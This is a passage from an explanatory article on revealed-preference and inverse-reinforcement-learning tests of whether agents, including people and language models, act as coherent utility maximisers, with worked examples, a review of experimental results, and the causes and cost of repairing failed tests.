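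If the return in an MDP is money, the tester can also measure the waste in euros by subtracting the observed policy's certainty equivalent from that of the best policy. A policy's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that has the same utility as the policy's lottery. Multiplying the utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the result. For the agent with the two menus, the waste in room 2 is 1 euro under the linear function and about 1.19 euros under the square root. Under the square, the waste is in room 1 and is about 21 euros.

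This measure also handles the case of the potter's neighbour, who received a sure 30 euros when she could have had a sure 40. She wasted at least 10 euros under every increasing utility function, even those that make her utility shortfall tiny. Like the score that divides by the range of policies, this measure is generally not convex. A tester could use the utility shortfall to search for the best-fitting function, then report the waste in euros under that function.

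## How easily behaviour passes, and what tests on people and machines have found

When an agent passes the test, the tester must also check whether an agent that maximises nothing would have passed. The test's power is how often it rejects such agents. Testers usually estimate it by calculating how often an agent that chooses at random would fail.

### Counting the policies that pass

Suppose an agent meets every pair from a list of outcomes and tosses a coin to choose from each pair. With three outcomes, like Ida's three huts, there are three pairs and 2³ = 8 possible policies. In two of these the choices form a cycle, one in each direction, and the other six follow a ranking. The coin-tossing agent therefore passes the test three times in four.

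| Outcomes | Pairs | Possible policies | Some non-constant utility fits | A strict ranking fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 (75%) | 6 (75%) |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 40 (63%) | 24 (38%) |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 480 (47%) | 120 (12%) |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 10,448 (32%) | 720 (2%) |

With four outcomes, 24 policies follow a strict ranking, one for each way of ordering the outcomes. Another 16 pass only the looser test. In these, the agent's choices among three outcomes form a loop, and it either always takes the fourth or always refuses it. Such a policy is optimal for a utility function that gives the three looped outcomes equal utility and the fourth a higher or lower one. An agent could therefore choose inconsistently among most of the outcomes and still pass because it always avoids one bad outcome.

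More outcomes make the test harder to pass only if the agent's choices can conflict. The earlier agent with two menus has four possible policies. No increasing utility function fits the policy it follows, but some increasing utility function fits each of the other three, so an agent that picked a policy at random would pass 75 per cent of the time. The test has no power when every deterministic Markovian policy passes, for example when paths never meet again after they separate.

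### Random shoppers

Stephen Bronars introduced this kind of benchmark into consumer theory in 1987. He simulated shoppers who pick a random point on each budget line and counted how many violated GARP.

No simulation is needed to find the chance that a shopper choosing at random would violate GARP on Ben's two budgets. A random week 1 purchase costs less than 10 euros at week 2 prices if it includes more than 3⅓ fish, which is true of a third of the budget line. Likewise, a random week 2 purchase has a one in three chance of costing less than 10 euros at week 1 prices. The shopper violates GARP only if both happen, so the chance is one in nine. On Anna's two budgets it is about 8 per cent, so about 92 per cent of random shoppers would pass, as Anna did.

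The test's power rises quickly with more data. If a random shopper makes five purchases at each of Ben's two sets of prices, the chance of a violation is 75 per cent. Power falls when the tester allows small violations. If an Afriat efficiency index of 0.8 counts as a pass, only 45 per cent of these shoppers fail.

Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success combines a test's power with its results. It is the share of observed agents who pass minus the share of all possible behaviour that would pass. If nine agents in ten follow a strict ranking, the measure is 0.15 with three outcomes and 0.78 with five. A class of utility functions that fits all behaviour scores zero, because both shares are 1. A tester can therefore use the measure to compare a narrow class with a broad one.

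A test can have high power against random choice but none against another alternative to maximising utility. Suppose an experimenter asks a program to divide 100 points between two accounts that convert points into money at different rates. A program that always answers "50 each", whatever the rates, passes perfectly on any number of budgets, because an even split maximises the product of the two payoffs at any rates.

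### Sampling reward functions instead of policies

A policy may be optimal for a large share of reward functions or only for a few peculiar ones, and the yes-or-no test treats both cases alike. Dylan Xu, Richard Ngo and Martín Soto proposed a score in 2024 that separates them. It compares two ways of generating a policy:

- Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks a random action in every state.
- Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws a random reward between −1 and 1 for every transition from one state to another, then picks at random from the policies that are optimal for those rewards.

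The coherence of a policy π₀ is the ratio of its probabilities under the two methods:

C(π₀) = P(π₀ | URS) / P(π₀ | UPS).

Uniform policy sampling makes every deterministic policy equally likely, so the score equals P(π₀ | URS) times the number of deterministic policies. A score of 1 means that the policy is equally likely under reward sampling and uniform policy sampling.

For example, the agent with two rooms can stay or switch in each room, so there are four policies and four random rewards. If γ is very close to 1, the best choice depends almost only on long-run average reward. The agent should then stay in room 1, stay in room 2, or alternate, whichever gives the highest average.

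| Policy | Probability under URS | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Go to room 1 and stay there | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| Go to room 2 and stay there | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| Always switch | 0.29 | 1.17 |
| Always stay, whichever room it is in | 0 | 0 |

Alternating is a little less likely to be optimal because it averages two random rewards, and an average is less often extreme. Always staying is optimal only if the two rooms are almost exactly equally good. All four policies are optimal for some reward function, so they would all pass a yes-or-no test, but their scores differ. The scores differ only because actions have lasting effects, and at γ = 0 all four policies score 1.

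In larger environments, almost no sampled reward function makes a given policy optimal, so direct counting is impractical. Xu and his co-authors instead generate half of their policies by each method and train a classifier to guess which method produced each one. If the classifier gives probability q that a policy came from sampled rewards, Bayes' theorem gives a coherence of q/(1 − q), so a policy with q = 0.8 scores 4.

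To give more weight to simple goals, they also tried a version that draws a random number k and gives random rewards to only k transitions, leaving the rest at zero. They tested it on small environments with ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and deterministic transitions, where every state had an action that kept the agent in place. The most useful feature for the classifier was the number of states where the policy chose to stay put. Random policies did this more often, as the two-room example suggests, while optimal ones tended to pass through states with more ways out.

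The score worked less well when the researchers made the transition probabilities random. The optimal policies were then spread almost evenly over all policies, which would put nearly every score close to 1. Their classifiers also failed to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards on every transition.

John Wentworth, who ties coherence to distant outcomes, objected that the measure allows a payoff at every step. He suggested checking whether any assignment of values to states fits the policy when there are no immediate payoffs. One of the authors replied that some assignment always fits, but Wentworth answered that this is true only if immediate payoffs are allowed. His counterexample was in effect the policy that always switches rooms, which fails his check although it scores 1.17 in the table.

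The author accepted the point and proposed marking off a part of the environment that contains no rewards, so that a policy can get reward only by leaving it. A tester could then measure how much the policy's choices there contradict one another. The author expected a useful measure to allow a few contradictions.

A follow-up experiment used Taxi, a small simulated game in which a program learns to collect a passenger and drop them off. The researchers trained 50 agents with random rewards only in final states and 50 with random rewards on every transition, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. They then tested the classifiers on new agents, including some trained on the game's normal rewards and copies of these with 70 to 80 actions changed so that they got stuck in loops. The classifiers' ratings of how coherent the agents were matched the researchers' expectations.

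There are two reasons to be cautious about the ratings. Agents trained on the normal rewards began to get lower ratings after about 10,000 rounds of training, which the researchers took as a sign that the classifier doesn't generalise to agents trained for much longer than its examples. Also, neither group of examples contained random policies, so a high rating means that an agent resembles those trained on sparse rewards, but doesn't show that it has passed a test that random agents fail.

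### Tests on people

Lazzati and Metelli ran one of the few tests of human choices in an MDP. They asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a game with five steps and four levels: low, medium, high and top. A player starts at medium and has three actions at each step:

- The safe action keeps the player at the same level and pays 0, 30, 100 or 500 euros, depending on the level.
- The risky action pays twice as much but has a one in five chance of dropping the player a level.
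- The climbing action pays nothing and has a one in three chance of raising the player a level.

Playing safe until the last step and then taking the risky action earns a guaranteed 180 euros. The policy with the highest average earnings, about 797 euros, keeps trying to climb until near the end.

The participants said what they would do at various levels, steps and running totals. Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned, so their policies were non-Markovian. Lazzati and Metelli take this as support for a model in which utility depends on the total return. But the finding is weak evidence by itself, because careless answers would look non-Markovian too. The questions covered nine totals for the medium level at step four, and someone answering at random would give the same answer to all nine less than one time in 6,000.

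A more demanding analysis in the paper's appendix measures how far each participant fell short of the best achievable expected utility, as a percentage of that best. The averages are below, next to the same measure for the potter's neighbour, who took a sure 30 euros when she could have had a sure 40.

| Utility function | Average shortfall, 15 participants | Shortfall of the potter's neighbour |
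|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28% | 25% |
| Square root | 13% | 13% |
| Square | 45% | 44% |

Lazzati and Metelli conclude that the square root describes the participants better than the linear function. But the square root also comes out best in the neighbour's column, even though her choice involved no risk, because it is flatter and makes any given loss of money a smaller share of the total. This could also explain the participants' result, so the averages can't show that they were averse to risk. A benchmark of random policies, scored under each function, would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't give one.

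The participants also answered eight questions about single gambles, such as what chance of winning 5,000 euros would be as good as a sure 300. Lazzati and Metelli used the answers to work out a personal utility function for each participant. Under these functions, the participants' policies in the game still fell short of optimal by 22 per cent on average. Lazzati and Metelli write that the square root fits every participant's behaviour better than the personal function does, but their table has two exceptions. The clearer one is participant 10, whose policy fell short by 2 per cent under the personal function and 25 per cent under the square root. Two participants came within about 1 per cent of optimal under all four functions, so their behaviour gives little information about which utility function they have.

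Experiments with budgets are much larger, though they test separate choices. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman gave nearly 1,200 Dutch adults 25 decisions, each asking them to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one, chosen by chance, would pay out. Their average Afriat index was about 0.88, against about 0.66 for simulated participants who chose at random. Most people were far more consistent than chance, but few were perfectly consistent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores from 0.881 to 0.980 across several experiments of this kind.

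Such a test with only two accounts can't detect a conflict like Ida's, which shows up only in a chain of three choices. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes an experiment in which people divide each budget three ways, which makes such conflicts possible.

### Budget tests on language models

The first tests of this kind on language models gave very high scores. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks about risk, time, sharing and food, and its average index was above 0.997 in each, according to *Revealed Rationality*. *Revealed Rationality* notes that the tasks had only two goods and fairly few budgets, and that harder tests would be easy to run because a language model can answer far more questions than a person.

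Wang and colleagues repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four models from 2024 and early 2025. They ran each task 100 times per model. In each run, the model made 25 decisions with its earlier answers still in its context.

| | Risk | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.953 | 0.968 |
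| People, averages in earlier experiments | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

All four models scored significantly higher than simulated agents that chose at random. This rules out random answers but not fixed rules such as "50 each", which would also score 1.000. To distinguish such a rule from a considered trade-off, a tester has to check whether the allocations change with the exchange rates.

The two smaller models became less consistent when the researchers put all 25 decisions in one prompt or replaced free answers with multiple choice. Putting the decisions together did not affect GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. Telling a model to act as a person of a certain age, sex or occupation made no significant difference to any of the four. However, Wen (2025), cited in *Revealed Rationality*, found that roles such as "biotechnology expert" made models violate GARP considerably more often. A tester therefore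 can't assume that a model has the same utility function under every prompt.

### Moral choices and other comparisons

Tests outside the budget format have given more mixed results. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models' moral choices fit a ranking. They gave each model pairs of short scenes in which someone violates a moral principle, such as fairness or loyalty, and asked which violation was worse. The scenes covered seven principles at six levels of severity, and each pair was shown in two orders, making 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer from the model's probabilities for the first word-piece of its reply, so they didn't need to repeat the questions.

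In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers the model favoured in each pair fitted a single ranking. Only 8 sets met a stricter standard, which required the model to favour the higher-ranked answer with a probability of at least 0.9. Six of those 8 came from GPT-5.2. In 13 sets, the probabilities could have come from a model that draws a ranking at random each time it chooses.

Wasson and colleagues present this as weak and unstable structure, but 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Seven principles make 21 pairs, which allow 2,097,152 patterns of favoured answers. Only 5,040 of these patterns, or 0.24 per cent, follow a strict ranking, so Selten's measure for these results is almost 0.60.

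Coin tossing may be the wrong benchmark, however. If the principles always appeared in the same order within their pairs, a model that favoured whichever scene came first would produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the order would reverse the ranking. Something close to this happened in one of the sets for the model Grok, where the violation ranked worst became the second least serious when the order was reversed. A ranking of moral principles should not depend on the order of presentation, but in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, changing the order altered the ranking or the pattern of violations.

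The researchers also averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 of its sets. On these averages, four of the five models each followed a single ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact, since for three of these models the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. But four models are unlikely to agree so closely by chance, so the averages may reflect a weak tendency that the models share, or something about the scenes they all read. The averaged ranking is still a poor guide to what a model will choose in a particular set. All the models answered without first reasoning in writing, and the results might differ if they did.

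*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits a utility function to part of a model's choices and checks it against the rest. It covers seven models and their choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted functions predicted 94.4 per cent of the remaining choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent in every case, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One function therefore summarises these choices well, but about one choice in 18 goes against it, so a test that allowed no errors would usually reject the models.

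*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms separately on models' choices between lotteries. *Revealed Rationality* summarises the results as widespread violations, though models that reason at greater length comply much better. In two of the four tests, including the one that mixes both options with a common lottery, the model is told to maximise money. A model that fails either of these has failed to follow an instruction, but some other utility function might still fit its choices.

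### Testing against a supplied utility function

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, test whether a model's choices fit one particular utility function, which they state in the prompt. In one example, the model must decide whether to offer a student extra support. The loss is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then drops out. To minimise the expected loss, the model should offer support whenever its estimate of the chance of dropping out is at least 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 9 per cent.

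The researchers first asked for the probability alone, then posed the decision in a fresh conversation and asked for the probability again. This separates the mistake of changing the estimate because the stakes have changed from the mistake of choosing an action that doesn't follow from the estimate. They used 200 cases from 20 data sets, five pairs of costs, eight wordings of the decision and two repetitions, giving 16,000 decisions. The six models were small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

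Before training, the models made both mistakes, even though each decision needed only a comparison with a threshold. Training on worked examples made them substantially more consistent, including on subjects and wordings that were not in the examples. A model that fails this test could still be maximising a different utility function, such as one that treats missed dropouts as twice as bad as stated.

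### From single choices to sequences

All these experiments on language models judge choices one at a time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) uses a setting a little closer to an MDP. Models decide whether to accept contracts, and the study tests whether their decisions maximise some increasing function of their total profit, given their own estimates of their chance of success. The lowest chance of success at which a model should accept a contract can depend on its circumstances, much as past earnings matter in Lazzati and Metelli's game. But the study measures the share of individual decisions that a threshold predicts, and does not compare the model's whole policy with the best available one.

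The budget tests also rest on an analogy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, while tests on language models treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase. A corresponding test for an agent that works through a long task would need the agent's choices from many states and a benchmark for how often random or rule-following policies pass in the same environment.

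## Finding out why behaviour fails the test

When an agent fails the test, at least one of the test's assumptions is false. The test assumes that the agent maximises a utility function in the chosen class. It also assumes that the agent knows the probabilities and options in the tester's model, sees the same state as the tester, discounts the future as the tester assumes, responds to nothing the model leaves out, makes no mistakes and can compare all its options. The failure doesn't show which assumption is false, so the tester has to check them separately.

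### Mistaken beliefs about probabilities

The agent with the two menus fails because its choice of a sure 50 euros in room 1 conflicts with its choice in room 2, where it picks a 9 per cent chance of 100 euros over a 20 per cent chance of 50. Suppose a wheel decides the 9 per cent chance, and the agent misjudges the width of the winning segment and believes the chance is 12 per cent. Its choice in room 2 then requires only that 0.12 ≥ 0.2 u(50).

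| | Under the true probabilities | Under the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 requires | u(50) ≥ 0.5 | u(50) ≥ 0.5 |
| Room 2 requires | u(50) ≤ 0.45 | u(50) ≤ 0.6 |
| Functions that fit | None | Any increasing function with u(50) from 0.5 to 0.6 |

With u(50) = 0.55, the agent thinks its choice has an expected utility of 0.12, against 0.11 for the alternative. The choice's actual expected utility is 0.09.

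A mistaken belief is a likely cause if the conflicts all involve the same chance event and disappear once the agent has watched that event many times. The tester can also offer two bets with the same prize, so that the choice doesn't depend on the agent's utility function. One bet pays 100 euros if the wheel wins. The other pays 100 euros if the agent draws one of 19 winning tickets from a box of 200, a chance of 9.5 per cent. If the belief about the wheel is the whole explanation, the agent must think the wheel has at least a 10 per cent chance of winning, because 0.2 u(50) is at least 0.1. It will therefore choose the wheel. An agent that knows the true chance will choose the tickets. So will an agent that knows the true chance but gives every small probability extra weight, and correcting that agent's beliefs would not make it pass.

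The mistake may also be the tester's. Counting how often the wheel wins would show whether it is, but the tester should also check the list of options. The potter's neighbour might have refused the dealer's 40 euros because he was offering a cheque she couldn't cash. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that errors about the available options can have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

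### Missing and private information

An agent that sees less than the tester will act the same way in states that the tester treats as different. For example, a courier might take the same road whether the bridge ahead is open or closed, because she can't see the bridge from the junction. The tester can tell her about the bridge and see whether she changes her route. If she does, the fair comparison is between her original policy and other policies that use only the information she had.

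An agent may also know more than the tester. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, describe a chief executive who can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. If she completes both, the project returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones.

| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't invest | 0 | 0 |
| Invests once, then pulls back | −1 | −1 |
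| Invests in both rounds | 2 | −2 |

Investing once and then pulling back can be reasonable, even though it loses 1 whatever the conditions, because she may have had good news before the first round and bad news before the second. If she expects to learn the truth between the rounds, she will gain 2 from starting if conditions are good and lose 1 if they are bad, so she should make the first investment whenever the chance of good conditions is at least one in three.

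With the same numbers, private information can't explain the behaviour of a large group of firms if more than two thirds of them invest and then pull back, because those firms lose more in total than the rest could gain.

Some single sequences of actions are also impossible to justify. In another of de Oliveira and Lamba's examples, a firm must bet on one of two technologies and receives 5 if it picks the right one and 3 otherwise. It can wait for more information, but waiting multiplies its payoff by δ. A firm that waits gets at most 5δ, while a firm that picks by coin toss now can expect 4 whichever technology is right, so no information could justify waiting if δ is below 0.8. At 0.8 or above, waiting makes sense for a firm that starts with even odds and will learn which technology is right.

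De Oliveira and Lamba's main theorem generalises the coin argument. No private information can justify a sequence of actions exactly when a single piece of advice would have improved on it in every state of the world. The agent must be able to follow the advice without knowing its own future choices, and the advice must never make any other sequence worse. "Don't invest if you are going to pull back" fails the first condition, because the chief executive doesn't yet know that she will pull back. "Never invest" fails the second, because it leaves her 2 worse off when conditions are good and she would have gone on. "Toss a coin now instead of waiting" meets both when δ is below 0.8.

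The theorem assumes that the tester knows the agent's utility function and that the agent's actions don't affect what it learns. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) removes the second assumption, which matters in a Markov decision process because agents often act to learn something. The first assumption is harder to drop because, as de Oliveira and Lamba note, a model that leaves information unrestricted can rule out behaviour only if it restricts preferences. In *Dynamic Choice and Common Learning*, Deb and Renou study a case where the researcher doesn't observe preferences either, but observes several agents who learn from the same information.

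If an agent has private information, its actions should help to predict events that the tester's model treats as random. For example, if chief executives have private information about business conditions, those conditions should turn out bad more often for executives who pull back than for those who carry on. The tester can check this in the records. If the agent is a computer program, the tester can rule out private information by controlling the program's inputs.

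### Discounting and history

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, the kind with a constant factor γ. But a large body of research cited by Skalse and Abate suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Suppose that a delay of t days divides the value of a sum of money by 1 + t:

| Choice | Value of 50 euros | Value of 60 euros a day later |
|---|---|---|
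| 50 today or 60 tomorrow | 50 | 30 |
| 50 in 10 days or 60 in 11 days | 4.5 | 5 |

This agent would pay a small fee now to receive the 60 euros on day 11, and another fee on day 10 to take 50 euros that day instead. Under exponential discounting, both decisions depend on whether γu(60) is greater than u(50), so no value of γ can justify paying both fees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem, in which a series of choices serves someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

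To check for this, the tester can offer the same two payments at several delays and see whether the agent's preference reverses. Rerunning the test with a hyperbolic formula requires a further assumption about whether the agent foresees its own change of mind, because an agent that does might refuse to pay the first fee.

If the agent acts differently in the same state depending on what happened earlier, the model may have left out something that matters to the agent, such as its past earnings. But Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) point out in *Dynamic Random Utility* that behaviour can also appear to depend on history when it doesn't. Suppose a tester combines records from many people and finds that those who drank tea yesterday are more likely to drink it today. Yesterday's tea need not have affected anyone, because people who like tea would choose it on both days. The tester can separate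 the two explanations by assigning yesterday's drink at random. If today's choice still depends on yesterday's drink, the past does affect behaviour, and the model should include it.

### Mistakes and limited computation

An agent that makes random mistakes will vary its action when it faces the same state repeatedly, and it will usually make a mistake less often when that mistake would reduce its return more. A common model of this is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ). Here Q is the expected return from taking the action and then behaving optimally, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. With two actions and β = 1, the agent picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if its Q is higher by 1, and 99.3 per cent of the time if it is higher by 5. The tester can look for this pattern by repeating the same choice and then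 increasing the difference in return between the actions.

Limited computation can instead produce the same mistake every time. To test for this, the tester can shorten the problem or give the agent more time to think. If the agent chooses well with two steps left but badly with ten, it probably has trouble planning ahead.

### Which wrong assumptions spoil the inferred reward

Any model of how an agent departs from optimal behaviour will be partly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors matter when a researcher uses such a model to infer a reward function. They call the researcher's assumed rule linking rewards to behaviour robust if, even though the agent follows a different rule, the inferred reward function is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one.

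| What the researcher assumes | What is actually true | Same optimal policies guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | The agent sometimes takes every action, but takes the optimal ones most often | Yes |
| Boltzmann rationality with one value of β | β has another value | Yes, and the ranking of all policies is also right |
| Optimal behaviour | The agent follows any other rule | No |
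| Any of these rules with one discount factor or set of transition probabilities | The agent uses others | No |

A researcher who assumes Boltzmann rationality treats the agent's most frequent action in each state as the best one. If the agent takes the best action most often, the inferred reward function has the right optimal policies, even if the agent's mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. Assuming optimal behaviour means treating every action the agent ever takes as one of the best, so a single mistake is enough to give the wrong answer.

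In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that an assumed discount factor, however close to the true one, doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward function. In 2022, they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to be enough.

The paper explains the theorem with a small environment, to which we add numbers here. An agent can go straight from a start state to a final state, or go through a middle state. Its true discount factor is 0.9, and it goes through the middle. A researcher who assumes a factor of 0.91 might infer a reward of −900 for the first step of this route, 995 for the second and 0 for the direct route. Under the assumed factor, the route through the middle is worth −900 + 0.91 × 995, or about 5, so it looks optimal. Under the true factor, it is worth −900 + 0.9 × 995, or −4.5, so the inferred reward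 function implies that the agent should have taken the direct route.

The two large rewards almost cancel, so a tiny change in the discount factor changes which route is better. A small change in a probability can have the same effect. If an action earns 100 when it succeeds and loses 100 when it fails, it is worth 0 on average at a success rate of 50 per cent and 2 at 51 per cent. That increase takes it from worse to better than an action that earns 1 for certain.

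These theorems describe the worst case and don't show that errors are usually this large. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Restricting the class of reward functions can also help. For example, if only one transition carries a reward and actions have deterministic results, the discount factor γ doesn't affect which policies are optimal. A tester who changes γ to turn a failure into a pass should therefore check whether the fitted function stays much the same across all plausible values of γ. If it doesn't, the pass is weak evidence of what the agent wants.

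### Incomplete preferences

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue that such preferences are everywhere in ordinary life. Adding a small bonus to one option can reveal them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever pays a euro more, but someone who can't rank them may still be unable to choose after the raise.

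Coherence arguments imply that these gaps can leave an agent worse off. For example, a collector might prefer a framed painting to the same painting unframed, but be unable to rank either against a piano. She might then swap the framed painting for the piano, and the piano for the unframed painting, ending up with something worse than she started with.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, has complete preferences as one of its axioms, but doesn't show that an agent without them will lose anything. Thornley proposes a rule that avoids the loss: never choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. After trading the framed painting for the piano, the collector would refuse to trade the piano for the unframed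 painting. This wouldn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the unframed painting to the piano.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems*, who had written a book on these losing trades, objected that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. Once the collector has the piano, she can no longer get the framed painting, so the commenter argued that she has no reason to refuse the unframed one. Thornley replied that he was discussing how advanced artificial agents might behave, and that they could follow his rule whether or not they had a reason to.

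John Wentworth thinks coherence arguments apply to the preferences an agent's choices reveal, whatever its internal preferences are like. On this view, failing the test still shows that no utility function in the class fits the choices, even if the agent fails because its preferences are incomplete. Thornley thinks such a failure is not enough to show that the agent has lost anything by its own standards.

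The collector's case shows how the two views fit together. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she starts with the framed painting or the piano, and she follows Thornley's rule.

| She starts with | What she does | She ends with |
|---|---|---|
| The framed painting | Swaps it for the piano, then refuses the unframed painting | The piano |
| The piano | Swaps it for the unframed painting | The unframed painting |

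Her swaps are optimal only if the piano is worth at least as much as the framed painting, and the unframed painting at least as much as the piano. But she prefers the framed painting to the unframed one, so no utility function over what she ends up with can fit her behaviour. She fails the test, although she does not in either case choose something worse than an option she has turned down.

Thornley's rule prevents waste within each run, but her complete policy is still wasteful. That policy gives her an even chance of the piano or the unframed painting, whereas refusing every swap would give her an even chance of the piano or the framed painting. If she had to choose between these lotteries before the coin toss, she would prefer the second.

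She could avoid this waste by choosing a complete policy before the toss and keeping to it. Suppose her preferences work like those of a committee whose members each have a utility function, and she prefers one lottery to another only if every member does. If she can also randomise between policies, any policy that the committee can't unanimously improve on is optimal for some weighted average of the members' utility functions, so she would pass the test. However, the weights might differ in another environment. A tester should therefore consider incomplete preferences as a cause when an agent passes in each environment separately but fails when one function has to fit them all.

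### The cost of repair

Each of these explanations lets the tester turn a failure into a pass, but it also lets other behaviour pass. An agent that picks its policy at random in the two rooms passes the original test 75 per cent of the time. If the tester allows the agent to hold any belief about the wheel, all four policies pass, so the test has no power.

Allowing only a limited error in the agent's estimate of each probability weakens the test less. The agent with the two menus still fails if the tester allows an error of up to half a percentage point, but passes if the tester allows a full point. The tester should therefore decide how large an error is plausible before seeing the choices, for example by measuring how well similar agents judge the width of a wheel's segments.

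Allowing for random mistakes can also remove the test's power. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that takes every action with positive probability fits Boltzmann rationality exactly for some reward function. If rewards can depend freely on states and actions, an agent that seems to make mistakes may be acting as Boltzmann rationality predicts for an odd set of rewards. Inferring an agent's values and biases from the same choices makes this problem worse.

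Trying several repairs in turn also makes an agent that chooses at random more likely to pass, even if each repair is modest. Suppose there are six repairs, and each would let such an agent pass 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A tester who tries all six and accepts any pass will pass the agent 47 per cent of the time.

A tester who didn't choose the repair in advance can check it on fresh data instead. The tester can use some of the agent's choices to select a repair and fit a utility function, then see whether both also fit the rest. New choices are an even better check if the tester designs them so that the repaired model could fail. The bet between the wheel and the 19 tickets is one such choice, because a mistaken belief about the wheel can explain the agent's original choices only if the agent bets on the wheel.

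## What a passed test reveals about what the agent values

On the scale from 0 to 100, every increasing utility function with U(40) of at least 50 fits the potter's decision to accept the dealer's 40 euros, but these functions can disagree about other gambles. If U(20) = 45 and U(40) = 60, she prefers a sure 20 euros to an even chance of 40 or nothing. If U(20) = 5 instead, she prefers the gamble. The tester has learned how she compares 40 euros with the auction, but little about her attitude to risk in general. This is called partial identification, which means that the data narrow the utility function to a set but not to a single function.

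### What behaviour leaves open about rewards

Some of the reward functions that make the behaviour optimal differ only by a positive multiple or an added constant. Rescaling each function so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1 removes that difference. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that if rewards depend only on the state, any other difference between two reward functions changes which policies are optimal in at least one environment.

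If rewards can depend on moves between states, potential shaping can change the rewards without changing which policies are optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell described this in 1999. The tester chooses a number Φ(s) for each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. The amount added on reaching a state cancels with the amount subtracted on leaving it, so over a whole run only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent's choices cannot affect.

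For example, suppose the agent with two rooms earns 1 for each step it begins in room 2 and 0 for each step it begins in room 1, with γ = 0.9. Its best policy is to go to room 2 and stay there. Now let Φ be −10 for room 1 and 0 for room 2.

| Move | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch from room 1 to room 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in room 2 | 1 | 1 |
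| Switch from room 2 to room 1 | 1 | −8 |

Every policy now earns 10 more from room 1 and the same as before from room 2, so the best policy is unchanged. But the original rewards suggest that the agent likes being in room 2, while the new ones suggest that it likes the rooms equally and enjoys moving from one to the other in one direction only. (The earlier rewards that made every policy in the two rooms equally good came from shaping the zero function with the same Φ.)

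Behaviour reveals even less about actions the agent doesn't take. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the reward functions that have the same optimal policies as a given one. To construct one, the tester can choose any number Ψ for each state as its value. For an optimal action, the expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state must equal the Ψ of the present state. For any other action, this total must be lower, but can be lower by any amount.

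With Ψ at 9 for room 1 and 10 for room 2, switching from room 1 must earn 0 and staying in room 2 must earn 1. Staying in room 1 can earn anything below 0.9, including −1,000, so the policy doesn't show whether the agent finds room 1 slightly worse or unbearable. If the tester sees only the agent's runs, the rewards in states the agent never visits can be almost anything. The only restriction Skalse and colleagues find is that the rewards for moving into those states must not make the detour worthwhile.

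Rewards that depend on the result of a chance event add a further difficulty, because different rewards can have the same average until the probabilities change. If an action succeeds half the time, rewards of 100 for success and 0 for failure average 50, and so do rewards of 500 and −400. At a success rate of 60 per cent, the averages become 60 and 140. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour can give that action any average reward in the new environment. They note that this result requires rewards that depend on the next state.

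### Agents that vary their actions

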